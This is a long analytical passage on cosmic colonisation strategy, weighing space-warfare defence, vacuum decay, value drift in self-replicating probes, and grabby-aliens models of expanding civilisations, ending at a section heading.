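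A value-seeker may lose less from these preparations than it seems. Pulling a sun-like star apart takes as much energy as the star gives out in tens of millions of years, which is well under 1% of its lifetime output. Left alone, such a star fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a giant, so habitats that fused the rest might end up with more energy. Millidge sees communication delays as a more serious problem. A very large, fast mind has to be compact, which makes it a good target. Agents that value such minds would therefore lose much more by spreading out than agents that value ordinary-sized happy lives.

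### Where the physics is weak

An anonymous review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes several steps in the essay, although it considers the conclusion probably right. Its best objection concerns the laser. Every beam spreads, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

*r* = 1.22 *λL*/*D*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. Millidge imagined mirrors thousands of kilometres across that could hit a target a few hundred kilometres in radius. With infrared light and a 10,000-kilometre mirror, the spot at Andromeda's distance would be about 6 million kilometres wide. To focus the beam to a radius of 300 kilometres, the attacker would need a mirror or an array about 100 million kilometres across. The review gives a figure at least a thousand times larger than this, which its own formula doesn't support.

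The correction matters less than one might expect, because a swarm of collectors around a single star could be wide enough to act as the array, and even the badly focused beam, at 10^35 watts, would break up an Earth-sized planet in several minutes. The review also correctly objects that emitters scattered across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, because no signal could cross the galaxy in time. But against a target on a predictable orbit, their firing times can be set thousands of years in advance.

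The review argues that deflecting a projectile takes more than a small push, and estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile aside at 25 metres per second would take 10^20 joules. That is probably too high, since light pressure alone could do it with less energy. But even 10^20 joules is under a millionth of the projectile's energy at 90% of light speed, so the defender could waste hundreds of thousands of shots and still use less energy than the attacker. Accuracy is a greater worry than energy, because a million-tonne projectile might break into a billion one-kilogram pieces near its target, and the defender would have to track and hit every dangerous one.

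Millidge's suggestion that a civilisation could shelter behind a black hole is less convincing. According to the review, a black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards, so its shadow is short and anyone farther back may receive a concentrated beam.

Neither side of this dispute works out how bright a small invader would be. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator weighs 30 grams. If it slowed from 99% of light speed over two centuries, it would release an average of about 2.6 megawatts, roughly the output of one wind turbine. The sail would add to this, perhaps by a large factor, but the invader would still be very faint compared with a fleet. Millidge expected invaders to be small self-copying probes looking for a neglected place to multiply. A defender therefore has to watch every star system in its galaxy, and can't rely on seeing the enemy brake. This may take little extra effort if its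 habitats are already spread throughout the galaxy, but a few oversights could do serious damage.

### The same war at shorter range

Millidge thought the defender's advantage would be much smaller between neighbouring stars or between factions that shared a galaxy. A rough calculation shows how quickly dodging stops working. Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by one metre per second in a direction the attacker can't predict, just after emitting the light the attacker uses to aim. The attacker has a beam with a radius of 300 kilometres and can fire 1,000 deadly shots a second.

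| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when the beam lands | How far the habitat has strayed | Time needed to sweep the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (the next galaxy) | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 9 million years |
| 50,000 light years (across a galaxy) | 100,000 years | 3.2 billion km | 3,500 years |
| 10 light years (neighbouring stars) | 20 years | 630,000 km | 74 minutes |
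| 1 light hour (one solar system) | 2 hours | 7 km | One shot |

The habitat can move faster or more often, but this uses up fuel. With a good fusion rocket, changing speed by one metre per second every million years would consume about 0.03% of the habitat's mass over ten billion years. If a nearby enemy forced it to make that change every year, it would burn half its mass in 25 million years.

Warning times also shrink. A projectile launched from a star 10 light years away at 90% of light speed arrives just over a year after the light from its launch. If the defender first sees it at a distance of one light hour, it hits less than seven minutes later, because it travels almost as fast as the light that reveals it.

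Within one solar system, distance and delay give the defender little help, though dispersal might. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in Earth orbit towards defence. This resembles, on a tiny scale, Millidge's argument for habitats. A large constellation can keep working after losing some satellites, but that shows only that a network can survive limited attacks. An expansion-only faction in the same solar system might be able to attack on a much larger scale, so a value-seeker has no good reason to rely on defence until the two sides are far apart.

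Shulman's two civilisations start only 10 light years apart, so they may never get that kind of distance. If both travel at nearly the speed of light, the first to reach a given galaxy has at most about ten years before the other arrives. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast the first arrival's industry grows. If it doubles every year, the first arrival will have a thousand times as much industry at its landing site when the rival appears, but if it doubles every five years, it will have only four times as much. The rival could also land at a star on the far side of the galaxy, and the two would then share it.

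Wiblin's patchwork of single-owner galaxies better describes rivals that start very far apart, since they would meet mainly along a border. Millidge allowed for short wars in galaxies that two colonisers reached at about the same time. If the rivals start close together, as Shulman's do, they could reach nearly every galaxy at about the same time.

### Torres and Cirkovic

Supporters of defence dominance picture mature civilisations confronting each other across the empty space between galaxies. In his Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), the writer Phil Torres considers a much earlier period, when humans have settled a number of nearby planets, and argues that colonisation could make human extinction more likely.

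Torres expects the colonists to become different species, through natural selection and even more through technology, and to develop different languages, religions and ways of thinking. They would have trouble understanding each other and might doubt that their neighbours were conscious. This would create a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it can't be sure of the other's intentions, and each sees the other's defences as preparations for attack. They might then end up fighting even if both wanted peace.

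On Earth, a government can keep such neighbours apart. Torres thinks distance rules this out in space. A ship flying at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581 d, one of the planets he mentions, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to return. He also doubts that the threat of retaliation would keep the peace, because if there were billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked it. Defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and even a brief period of vulnerability could be enough for a civilisation to be destroyed. Another essay, *Colder Wars*, goes further and calls pre-emptive strikes in space "nigh-guaranteed", comparing them to early Cold War proposals for the United States to attack Russia before it had many bombs.

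The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument and concludes that it shows only that colonists without a common government couldn't rule out a catastrophic war. The post suggests that isolation would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over and no reason to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. They would have reason to care about an expansion-only neighbour, however, because it would try to take the same stars.

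The most direct reply is Cirkovic's (2018) *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He objects that Torres treats settling the solar system, nearby stars and other galaxies as one activity, although signals take hours to cross the solar system, years or decades to reach nearby stars and millions of years to reach other galaxies. He also rejects Torres's suggestion, in the academic article that the Nautilus piece summarises, that someone might build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take the energy in more than 3,000 suns' worth of matter and at least ten million years, which would give the victims plenty of time to respond.

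In smaller wars, Cirkovic expects defenders of a planetary system to have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. Someone who wanted resources would do better to go to undefended stars, since more than a billion would remain even if colonists had settled 99% of the galaxy's stars. He accepts that a violent ideology might still lead to war, but thinks its followers would find it easier to spread their message by radio.

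The distances in the table suggest that Torres and Millidge could both be right. Torres's colonies are 10 or 20 light years apart, a distance at which a surprise attack is a serious danger and dodging gives little protection. Cirkovic's estimate of the defender's advantage at that range is an informal judgement, and he warns that nobody has studied the strategy of such wars seriously. His point about undefended stars is stronger, but it holds only while free galaxies remain, because after that the expansion-only agent can't look elsewhere.

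Cirkovic also argues that aggression is a product of natural selection and that beings who have left biology behind would probably lose it. But on the frontier Hanson describes, selection for speed could produce aggressive agents again, even if nobody designed them. Shulman's "locusts" may also have wanted to expand from the beginning.

### Leaving nothing to take

A defender who is losing can destroy what the invader came for. Sandberg used this scorched-earth threat to justify treating claimed territory as safe. A species that can convert matter into energy can scatter its resources before it is defeated, so the invader uses up resources on the war and gains none. Sandberg made an exception for invaders with "goals other than resources".

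An expansion-only agent doesn't fit neatly on either side of this exception. While there are free galaxies to reach, it needs fuel to reach them, and a war that makes it poorer also makes it slower. At that stage the threat should deter it almost as well as it deters a paperclip maximiser, which Wiblin uses as his example of an agent that would gain nothing by invading. After the free galaxies run out, the agent no longer has to save its fuel for anything, and the result depends on exactly what it wants:

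- If it values territory for its own sake, a burned galaxy still counts as a gain, so the threat fails.
- If it values consuming things itself, the defender can deny it the galaxy, and the threat may work.
- If it wants everything consumed and doesn't care who does it, the defender is threatening to help.

An expansion-only agent by definition both spreads and consumes, so the threat would probably remove only part of its motive. This weakness appears once the universe is full, just when the value-seeker had planned to stop racing and turn to good lives.

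Retaliation may work better than scorched earth against an expansion-only agent, because it can take away territory the agent already holds. Millidge's hidden weapons would be useful for retaliation even if they couldn't save the defender. But retaliation faces the same difficulties as the original attack, and if the agent has dispersed its industry, it would be as hard to hurt as a defender that has done the same.

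The defender must also be able to carry out the threat. If it can freely convert matter to energy, as Sandberg assumes, a few millionths of a star's mass would supply enough energy to blow the rest apart. If it has only the star's light, it needs tens of millions of years to collect that much energy, but it would have at most a few hundred thousand years' warning of an attack from Andromeda. Cirkovic limited his version of the argument to resources other than stars, which are easier to destroy, but if defenders destroyed only those, the invader would still get most of the matter.

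However, a value-seeker would have little reason to hesitate before burning a galaxy it has lost to an agent that will do nothing good with it, because it loses nothing more by doing so. It would have more to lose if the invader also planned to create happy lives.

### A rival willing to spend everything

Deterrence and physical defence require different budgets. Suppose an attacker must spend *k* times as much as the defender to take a galaxy worth *V*. If the attacker only wants resources, the defender is safe when it spends *V*/*k*, however rich the attacker is, because conquest would then use up as many resources as it gains. If the attacker is ready to spend its entire wealth *A*, the defender has to spend *A*/*k*, because the attacker will stop only when it runs out.

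| Attacker's cost for each unit spent on defence | Share of a galaxy spent to deter a resource-seeker | Share spent to resist an equally rich expansion-only agent | Share spent to resist one 1,000 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | More than the galaxy contains |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the value of *k*. The energy needed to deflect a projectile suggests that *k* could be a million or more for projectiles alone, but misses, decoys, sensors and the search for hidden probes would all reduce it. In the model, the outcome of a war depends only on the total resources each side uses, but a surprise attack on an unprepared galaxy might succeed with very few.

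Still, the last column shows why an argument about equal opponents isn't enough. The anonymous review objects that Millidge's symmetrical set-up assumes part of its result, and this objection matters most for a value-seeker that has lost the race. If a small speed penalty had left it with a thousandth of the reachable universe, its rival would have about 1,000 times its resources. A tenfold defensive advantage would protect it from an equal but not from this rival. A value-seeker's ability to hold its territory therefore depends partly on how much it won in the race.

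Distance limits how much of its wealth the rival can use. Help from galaxies billions of light years away would take billions of years to arrive, and help from some galaxies could never arrive. Cosmic expansion will eventually prevent attacks between galaxy clusters. Sandberg puts their separation about 100 billion years from now, so a value-seeker that wants to use its resources over trillions of years has to defend them against outsiders only at the beginning. If defence used up 1% of its holdings every billion years until the separation, it would keep 37% of them, and at 0.1% it would keep 90%. An enemy inside the same cluster would remain within reach forever, which is another reason to avoid sharing one.

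### What the 80% estimate leaves out

The commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%. When another reader asked why he was so confident, he gave only a short argument. He said that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever gets to some resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what an attacker would need. He acknowledged as a major difficulty that the most efficient structures might be too cumbersome to dodge attacks, so defenders would have to give them up. He also worried that an attacker might be able to set off supernovae or collapse large bodies into black holes.

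His figure is a personal judgement that covers several kinds of war at once. The evidence supports about 80% or more for prepared galaxies millions of light years apart. There is much weaker support for that figure between neighbouring stars, and almost none within one solar system.

The expected loss of about 20% assumes that value-seekers lose everything when defence fails and nothing when it works. Both assumptions are too simple. Value-seekers might keep something even where attacking takes few resources, for example by using their own resources quickly, as Shulman suggested. And successful defence doesn't recover territory that a rival reached first or resources burned on the way. Suppose value-seekers win half of the reachable universe and burn a fifth of that half. They have 40% of the maximum left before any war. If they have an 80% chance of holding it, they can expect to keep 32%.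 On average, they lose 8% of the maximum to conquest, after losing 60% in the race.

### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay would bypass all of these defences. It is possible only if empty space is metastable, meaning not yet in its most stable state. A violent enough event might then start a collapse that spread at almost the speed of light, so the defender would get almost no warning, as with a laser. Dispersed habitats wouldn't survive it any better than planets, and weapons couldn't stop it.

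Torres imagines a suicidal cult using a particle accelerator to trigger vacuum decay. Cirkovic calls it misleading to say that our universe appears to be metastable, since physicists lack the complete theory that would settle the question. The commenter who favoured defence dominance thought there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause something like vacuum decay, based on what he had heard from well-informed people. He did not include this possibility in his 80% estimate, because vacuum decay destroys resources without anyone capturing them.

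A value-seeker keeps what it has settled only if its defence works and it escapes vacuum decay. Suppose there is a 40% chance that vacuum decay is possible and, if it is, an even chance that somebody eventually triggers it everywhere that matters. The value-seeker then has an 80% chance of escaping it. If defence independently has an 80% chance of working, the value-seeker's chance of keeping its territory is 64%.

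An expansion-only agent would not normally want to trigger vacuum decay, because the collapse would destroy its territory and end its expansion. Threatening to trigger it is therefore the one form of scorched earth that should deter an agent that values territory for its own sake. But a defender that relied on this threat would endanger every other civilisation within range, and an accident would be irreversible. Another reader described an agent that might gain from actually causing a collapse. If it wanted to use its resources quickly and its rivals wanted to use theirs slowly, it could start a collapse deep inside its own region. The outer parts would last long enough for it to use, but nobody else would find them worth fighting over. The commenter agreed that this was possible in principle.

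Distance is the only known protection. A collapse that began here today could eventually reach everything in the affectable universe, including any colony we could ever establish. One that began much later would reach less, because cosmic expansion would already have carried many colonies too far away. Once expansion has separated the clusters, a collapse in one can't reach the others.

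## Whether values stay fixed as colonies multiply

A value-seeker could win and defend a galaxy but still get nothing from it if by then the colonists no longer wanted to create good lives. Shulman's plan depends on colonies passing on an instruction for a very long time before anyone carries it out. Copying errors could damage the instruction, or the colonists could change their minds about it. Selection could make either problem much worse by multiplying the colonies whose changes helped them spread.

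Selection needs colonies that differ in how fast they spread, daughter colonies that inherit the difference, and enough generations for it to build up. Much of the variation in speed would come from luck, which isn't inherited. A colony beside a rich star can launch early, but its daughters depend on whatever stars they reach.

Daughter colonies would inherit differences in design or goals, probably far more exactly than animals inherit traits. Exact copying helps a value-seeker only until a mutant appears, because the mutant's descendants will copy its goal just as exactly. There could be anywhere from a few dozen to ten million generations, depending on how often colonists stop.

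### Protecting the instruction from copying errors

The simplest protection is majority voting. Suppose a probe stores three copies of each bit of its instruction, and each copy has an independent chance *p* of one in 1,000 of flipping between checks. At each check the probe adopts the version that at least two copies share. An error gets through only if two or three copies have flipped:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003

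That is three in a million. With five copies the chance falls to about one in 100 million.

A one-gigabyte instruction contains eight billion bits. Suppose colonists settle 10^22 stars, and copy and check the instruction once at each. If they stored 25 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit anywhere in the reachable universe would be about one in three.

Carrying 25 copies instead of one might raise Shulman's speed penalty from one part in a trillion to 25 parts in a trillion. Against a neighbour 10 light years away, that would lower the value-seeker's share from 49.9% to 48.6%. The actual loss should be smaller, because better codes need much less storage and an expansion-only rival also has to protect its own blueprints.

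A probe drifting between galaxies would have to power up occasionally to repair its memory before too many errors accumulate. If it waited until a tenth of the copied bits had flipped, a majority vote among three copies would give the wrong value for 2.8% of bits. Voting can't help if one fault corrupts every copy, the vote counter is defective, or the founders wrote the wrong instruction.

### What a single mutant could take

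Suppose these safeguards fail once, at a colony 1,000 light years from home, and the colony becomes expansion-only. The territory its descendants take depends on how much the old values had been slowing it down. The earlier geometry for two rival civilisations gives the following shares of a reachable universe 15 billion light years in radius. The second and third rows use the earlier example, in which colonies stay for 50 years and double their resources every year.

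| What the mutant gives up | Speed gained | Share if it can fly through others' territory | Share if it must go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the instruction | One part in a trillion | One part in 180,000 | Less than one part in seven billion |
| A scruple that costs 1% of resources at launch | One part in 80,000 | Nearly everything | 0.16% |
| Spending a tenth of resources on good lives | 1.3 parts in 10,000 | Nearly everything | 1.7% |

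One mutant therefore poses little danger to a value-seeker that only postpones its aims. Mutants that arise farther out each take less territory, but more colonies could produce them. The danger is much greater for value-seekers that have scruples or consume resources at the frontier. If probes can cross foreign territory, one early defector could take almost the whole reachable universe from these value-seekers.

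### Errors in the machinery

Replicating probes can stop working even if their software stays intact, because a slightly inaccurate machine tool makes a less accurate one, and the errors grow with each generation. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggested that this might explain why we haven't found alien replicating probes in our solar system.

He took the idea from cells. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, also build the proteins for new ribosomes. Below a critical accuracy, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, the error rate stabilises, as it normally does in living cells.

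In Kowald's model, probes lose 5% of their function in each generation and take longer to copy themselves as they degrade. They can't reproduce once they fall below 10% of their original function. The stars are 5 light years apart, and the probes fly at 1% of light speed. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. The expansion stops after 45 generations, 225 light years from home.

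The 5% figure is illustrative, and Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the collapse. He argues that they would have no reason to, because extra precision makes replication slower and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would gain little from distant stars. But in this competition, both the value-seekers and their expansion-only rivals care about distant stars for their own sake. Kowald also gave every line of probes the same rate of decline. If some lines were more accurate, they would keep spreading after the others had stopped, so selection would favour accuracy.

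Long hops would make the problem much easier because they mean fewer generations. Even at Kowald's 5% loss per generation, a probe would keep about a fifth of its function after 30 generations. To last ten million generations, it could lose no more than about one part in four million each time.

### When colonists change their minds

Error-correcting codes protect the instruction from accidental changes, but they can't stop an intelligent colony from understanding it and deciding to do something else. Kowald assumed that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". Shulman's probes, however, need an artificial intelligence capable of running a colony, and that intelligence might question its mission and change its mind.

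In *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), the sociologist William Bainbridge simulated colonists whose values change. He assumed that culture changes at random, mostly in matters of little practical value. The simulated civilisations grew into very irregular shapes, left habitable worlds near home uncolonised and expanded more slowly than models without cultural drift predict. Hanson cites the work as evidence that selection can appear even over relatively small distances.

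On Bainbridge's assumption, colonists would stop caring about good lives in the remote future, because these have no practical value to a frontier colony, but they would keep the knowledge of how to build fast probes. However, Bainbridge was modelling societies, and the designers of a probe might be able to choose which parts of its mind can change.

A colony's own motives should also help keep its values fixed. An agent that wants good lives to exist has a reason to keep that goal, because a successor with a different goal would create fewer good lives. This works best when the goal is precise, like a paperclip maximiser's. A colony told to create flourishing has to decide what flourishing is, and after a billion years of thought it might reach an answer that would horrify the founders.

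The founders might even want colonies to reconsider their values. A commenter on Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, found it bizarre to dictate a change of values to beings billions of years in the future, since our descendants will know better than we do what they want. If he is right, a perfectly protected instruction could preserve our mistakes, but if he is wrong, letting colonies reconsider could lose everything the founders hoped for. Expansion-only agents have much less of this problem because their goal leaves less to work out.

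Voting among copies can protect against copying errors, which strike each copy independently, but it gives little protection against a change of mind, because identical minds that meet the same argument will probably draw the same conclusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some argument would persuade a probe to stop valuing good lives. If 1,000 probes all think alike, there is still a 10% chance that all of them will stop, even if they vote. Selection plays no part in this change, because the probes don't differ.

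Selection matters if colonies learn from their circumstances and pass what they learn on through their seeds. Suppose that in each generation 1% of value-seeking colonies give up the goal of good lives, and their descendants never return to it. About 74% of lineages would still have the original goal after 30 generations, but practically none would after 1,000, even if giving it up didn't help any colony expand faster.

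As a safeguard, each colony could give its seeds the founders' original instruction, whatever the colony had come to believe. Similarly, what an animal learns during its life generally doesn't alter the genes it passes on. But a colony that has changed its goal still controls the factory. It would follow the rule only if it still wanted to, or if a separate system that it couldn't tamper with inspected the seeds before launch.

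### Probes that eat other probes

Mutants could also spread by using other probes as raw material. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether such predators could keep the number of probes in our galaxy so low that we wouldn't notice any. He simulated 500 stars at roughly the sun's distance from the centre of the Milky Way. He modelled the predator and prey populations at each star with equations that ecologists use for animals, and let some probes of both kinds move between neighbouring stars.

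Forgan didn't include a mutation rate. Predators were present from the start and could reproduce only by consuming prey. The two populations rose and fell before stabilising when conditions were the same at every star, but the totals kept fluctuating when growth rates or resources varied between stars. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, so Forgan rejected predation as an explanation for the missing probes.

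In Forgan's basic case, his equations imply that the prey at each star settle at about a twentieth of the number the star could support. That leaves plenty of probes for an astronomer to find, but if the prey are value-seekers, they have lost about 95% of what they might have had.

Predators would also have trouble catching the frontier. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators have to stop and replicate just as the original probes do. A mutation behind the frontier starts a new expansion inside the old one, and if both move at the same speed, the inner expansion never overtakes the outer.

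Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that Forgan's predators were too specialised. A probe that starts eating its relatives would probably still be able to use asteroids. With *x* original probes and *y* predators, their model is

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

Here *α* is the growth rate of the originals, *A* is the rate at which predators grow on ordinary resources, and *γ* is the predators' death rate. Predation removes originals at the rate *βxy* and adds predators at the rate *δxy*. Originals mutate into predators at the rate *B*.

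In the main example, *B* is 0.01, a hundredth of the originals' growth rate. The originals die out, and the predators replace them and spread. This still happens if *B* is zero and a single mutation starts the process. The predators win by eating the originals, even though without prey they would grow more slowly, at a net rate of 0.75 compared with 0.99 for originals without predators.

The model has no geography, and it gives the original probes no effective defence because Chen and colleagues define the predator as whichever side benefits when the two meet. Even so, together with the argument about the frontier, it suggests that the original probes might survive only at the moving edge, which is a problem for value-seekers because the good lives were supposed to come into being behind it. Settled colonies might be able to fight the predators off, but the predators would start out among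 them, at the short distances where defence is weakest.

Founders could include a "kill code" that disables any probe that has changed too much. Chen and colleagues advise against it. If a probe's ability to recognise its relatives is tied to its ability to gather resources, one mutation might damage both and produce predators that can eat only the originals. The total population would then stop growing exponentially. That is a good reason to avoid a kill code if the designer wants as many probes as possible, of any kind. A value-seeker might prefer these specialised predators, because in the model they leave some of the originals alive, while unspecialised predators leave none.

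### Evidence from spreading animals

The idea that a frontier selects for speed has better support from animals than from simulated probes. The evidence includes the bean beetles in Ochocki and Miller's experiment and the cane toads that people brought to Queensland in 1935. The toads' front advanced about 10 kilometres a year at first, and more than 50 by the early 2000s. Toads at the front had longer legs and moved farther than those in areas settled long before. Much of this can happen without fighting, because the fastest toads in each generation arrive at the front together and breed with each other.

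*Trade-offs and the evolution of life-histories during range expansion* (Burton, Phillips and Travis, 2010) models animals that divide limited resources between dispersal, reproduction and the ability to compete in crowded conditions. Animals are sparse at the expanding front, so selection there favoured dispersal and reproduction at the expense of competitive ability.

If the same trade-off applied in space, the winners of a long race might be bad at keeping what they had won. Slower value-seekers could follow them and take over the older oases, like the second wave of settlers that Hanson mentioned. Their success would depend on how much a colony has to give up to be fast. Unlike an animal, which can't easily rebuild its body for a new way of life, a colony could launch its seeds first and then turn its factories over to weapons.

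The comparison with toads also fails in ways that favour fixed values. The toads had plenty of room to get faster, whereas advanced probes might start close to the top speed that dust and heat allow. Sexual reproduction also kept giving the toads new combinations of genes, and error-checked probes would have no equivalent. But a fleet could have variation from the start, as the beetles did through their mixed ancestry, if a civilisation's factions each launched their own design of probe.

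### Would the expansionists destroy themselves?

Some astronomers have argued that selection favours restraint. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that aggressive civilisations don't last long once they have weapons capable of destroying them, and that those that survive have learned to live in mutual respect. According to a passage that Hanson quotes, this must hold with very high precision for every state and individual. Only the societies least likely to conquer the galaxy would then last long enough to settle much of it. Papagiannis drew a similar conclusion from the limits to growth.

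Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes another argument by Sagan and Newman, about a society of people who don't age. They would have to limit their population strictly, and space travel would be riskier for them than staying at home. If attitudes to risk are inherited, selection would gradually remove everyone without a strong desire to live as long as possible. The civilisation would become committed to staying as it is and have little interest in the stars.

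Hanson complained that astronomers based such predictions on their intuitions about societies. He also noticed that if expansion is slow, the galaxy could be full of aliens who have never visited us, which encourages people searching for them. He wanted formal models showing which assumptions led to which conclusions. His own frontier model, like Buhler's thesis about grabby values, gives reason to expect that expansionist values will become more common.

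Sagan and Newman say that their argument about people who don't age holds "assuming no initial differential replication", meaning that nobody starts out leaving more descendants than anyone else. Colonisation breaks this assumption, because colonists can have large families on empty worlds while those at home limit theirs. Even if selection made the home population more cautious every century, the descendants of the people who left would still occupy the frontier.

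Papagiannis's limits have a similar gap. The distances between stars may well stop a civilisation from importing enough material to keep growing at home, but they give it no reason to stop founding colonies if it wants colonies. An expansion-only agent doesn't need anything sent back.

The idea that everyone would learn restraint is even harder to defend. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) says that many arguments from sustainability commit a "monocultural fallacy" by treating a whole civilisation, or all civilisations, as if they shared a single culture. Forgan makes the same criticism and adds that, with good enough technology, a very small group could launch a fleet of replicating probes in defiance of everyone else.

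The claim about weapons is stronger. Starling and Forgan's simulation gives it some support, and every expansion-only civilisation that blew itself up at home would leave one fewer rival for value-seeking agents. But a war in one solar system can't kill colonists who have already left for others. An expansion-only agent also has good reason to be careful before launch, since it can't spread if it is dead.

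In *Against Grabby Expansion*, Sebastian (2026) claims that the burdens of expansion grow faster than its reach, so expansionists exhaust themselves before they colonise much. He offers his simulation only as an illustration of this argument, not as independent evidence for it.

Suppose Sagan and Newman are right about the weapons, and 99 out of every 100 expansion-only civilisations destroy themselves before launching a probe, while restrained civilisations all survive and stay at home. The one remaining expansion-only civilisation can take every star the others have decided not to use. A high failure rate among rivals helps value-seekers mainly by giving them more time to launch first.

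## What models of expanding civilisations show

A value-seeker that has dealt with its rivals at home may still meet others from far away. How soon this happens depends on how often expanding civilisations arise and how fast they spread. Researchers have tried to infer both from the fact that we exist 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang and see no sign of other civilisations.

### The grabby aliens model

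In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published a widely discussed model of expanding civilisations. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, keeps other grabby civilisations from arising there and lasts until another one displaces it. The chance of such a civilisation appearing rises as a power of time, and the model's three parameters are that power, the birth rate and the expansion speed.

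The power law comes from the idea that life had to pass several "hard steps", each of which normally takes far longer than the time available on a planet. The chance of completing all *n* steps by time *t* then grows as *t*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Medical researchers use the same law to model cancer, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

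On the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, each step tends to take about as long as the time left over. Earth's habitable span is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four steps. Life first appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues used six as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

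This law makes humanity look early. Most stars outlast the sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so life on their planets would have much longer to complete the steps. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of advanced civilisations should arise as early as ours. Even if no planet lasted more than 10 billion years, with six steps we would still be among the earliest 11%.

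Hanson and colleagues explain why humanity appeared so early by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty regions where later civilisations could arise. To estimate how often grabby civilisations arise, they treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations begin. This assumes only that our descendants could become grabby, not that they will.

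Hanson and colleagues infer how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. In their model, these civilisations already hold between a third and a half of the universe when a typical new one begins. If they spread slowly, we would probably see their regions in the sky, looking much larger than the full moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light that reveals them, so most places that could see them have already been overrun. Speeds below about a third of light speed therefore fit the evidence badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is more than half the speed of light.

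| | Half of light speed, power of 6 | Three-quarters of light speed, power of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| When civilisations begin, after the Big Bang (middle half of cases) | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time until one meets another (middle half of cases) | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Time until meeting in the unluckiest 1% of cases | Under 19 million years | Under 6 million years |

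They estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density they use, each civilisation's region would have a radius of 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. By volume, that is between about 1/400,000 and 1/1,300 of Ord's affectable universe.

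### Olson's models

The physicist S. Jay Olson began modelling expanding civilisations several years earlier. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, he treated them like bubbles in boiling water, which appear at random and grow until they run into each other. He tied the rate at which new civilisations start expanding to the number of Earth-like planets old enough to have produced intelligence. Since nobody knows what fraction of those planets produce an expanding civilisation, he tried rates spanning five orders of magnitude.

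In Olson's main example, one new civilisation appears every billion years in a volume equal to 100 cubes, each a billion light years on a side. If they expand at half the speed of light, they hold 88% of the universe today. A civilisation starting now would end up with about a third of one cube, while a very early one would get hundreds of times as much. Olson chose these numbers for convenience and didn't present them as a forecast.

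In another example, probes travel at 94% of light speed but colonists take 800 million years to transform the places they reach. Civilisations then hold almost 99% of the universe today, but they are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space. Seeing no civilisations is therefore weak evidence that none are approaching.

Olson estimated the rate itself in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*. He used the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which someone in exactly our position was more likely to exist. This pulls in two directions. More civilisations would give more chances for one like ours, but if too many of them expanded, they would have overrun our galaxy before we appeared. When Olson balanced the two, nearly everything dropped out except the speed *v*, measured as a fraction of light speed:

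expected number of visible civilisations = 1/*v*³ − 1

chance that at least one is visible = 1 − *v*³

If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, we should expect about seven to be visible, with an 87.5% chance that at least one is. At 90% of light speed, the chance falls to 27%.

The same equations imply that, before anyone searches the sky, we should expect others to occupy half of the universe already, whatever their expansion speed *v*. If a complete search found nobody, the expected share would fall to *v*³/(1 + *v*³), which is 11% at half of light speed and 42% at 90%. Even then, Olson's formula implies that expanding life would eventually occupy about 95% of the universe if it spread at half of light speed, and more at higher speeds.

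### Why the estimates differ

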